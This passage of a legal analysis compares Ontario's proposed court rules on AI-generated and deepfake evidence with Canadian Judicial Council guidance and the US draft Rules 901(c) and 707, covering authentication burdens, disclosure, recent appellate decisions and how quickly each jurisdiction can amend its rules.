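Capra told the committee about two recent decisions on authenticating videos. A New York appeal court excluded a video because it was insufficiently authenticated. The dissent complained that the majority was making the proponent prove in every case that a video isn't a deepfake. A federal court in Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. Capra said both cases would have been decided differently under draft Rule 901(c).

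In October 2026, the law blog internetcases (*Posts tagged with "AI"*) reported that the Iowa Supreme Court had ruled that a party's mere suggestion that a video could be a deepfake was not enough to keep it out. The decision is similar to Justice Jones's in Medow and suggests that courts can reject vague claims of fakery without a new rule. The New York and Virginia decisions are a better argument for a rule, because they concern who has to prove what once a claim is specific.

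Courts can also control AI material that a party openly discloses. Disclosure prevents deception, but the judge still has to consider how the material will affect the decision. The same blog describes an Arizona appeal decision that overturned a manslaughter sentence because the dead victim had appeared at the hearing as an AI-generated personality. Nobody could have mistaken the appearance for a genuine recording, but the appeal court still found the sentencing unfair.

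### Ontario's choices compared with the others

| | Ontario, October 2026 summary | Canadian Judicial Council guidance | US drafts, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding once approved and filed | None | None unless adopted |
| What triggers an inquiry into a suspected fake | Proof that the item could reasonably be AI-generated | Specific evidence, such as gaps in the file's history | Enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication |
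| Burden on the proponent | To bring evidence of authenticity; how much is unclear | As under existing law | To show that the item is more likely than not authentic |
| Disclosure | The court may require the system, training data, inputs and prompts | Early disclosure and original files encouraged | Notice of AI output offered without an expert, and of deepfake challenges |
| Consequence | Undisclosed AI content is presumptively inadmissible | Often less weight; existing penalties for knowing fabrication | Exclusion if the proponent fails to prove authenticity or reliability, or gives no notice of AI output offered without an expert |

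Ontario's proposal and the American drafts both set consequences for failing to disclose AI use, but they cover different evidence. Draft Rule 707 would exclude AI output offered in place of an expert's opinion if the party gave no reasonable notice. Ontario's presumption, as Wilbur describes it, covers undisclosed AI content in general, so it could also apply to a genuine voice message if the cyclist cleaned it up with an app and forgot to disclose that. If the driver challenged the message under draft Rule 901(c), the cyclist could still use it after showing that it was authentic.

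The ordinary federal test of authenticity is in Rule 901, so the American committee can propose a stricter one in the next subsection of the same rule. Ontario's ordinary test is in a statute that its Committee can't amend, so copying the second step of the American draft would be legally riskier in Ontario.

Ontario can change its rules faster than the United States can. The regulation filed in August 2026 took five weeks to get from the Committee to the attorney general's approval, while an American rule needs more than two years after publication. This speed arguably gives Ontario less need to act now, because it can respond quickly if deepfakes start appearing. It also makes an early attempt less risky than it would be in Washington, because Ontario can correct a bad rule quickly. That second argument is stronger for the disclosure provisions, where a mistake mostly wastes time and money,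 than for the presumption, because someone whose genuine recording was excluded may already have lost the case by the time the Committee amends the rule.
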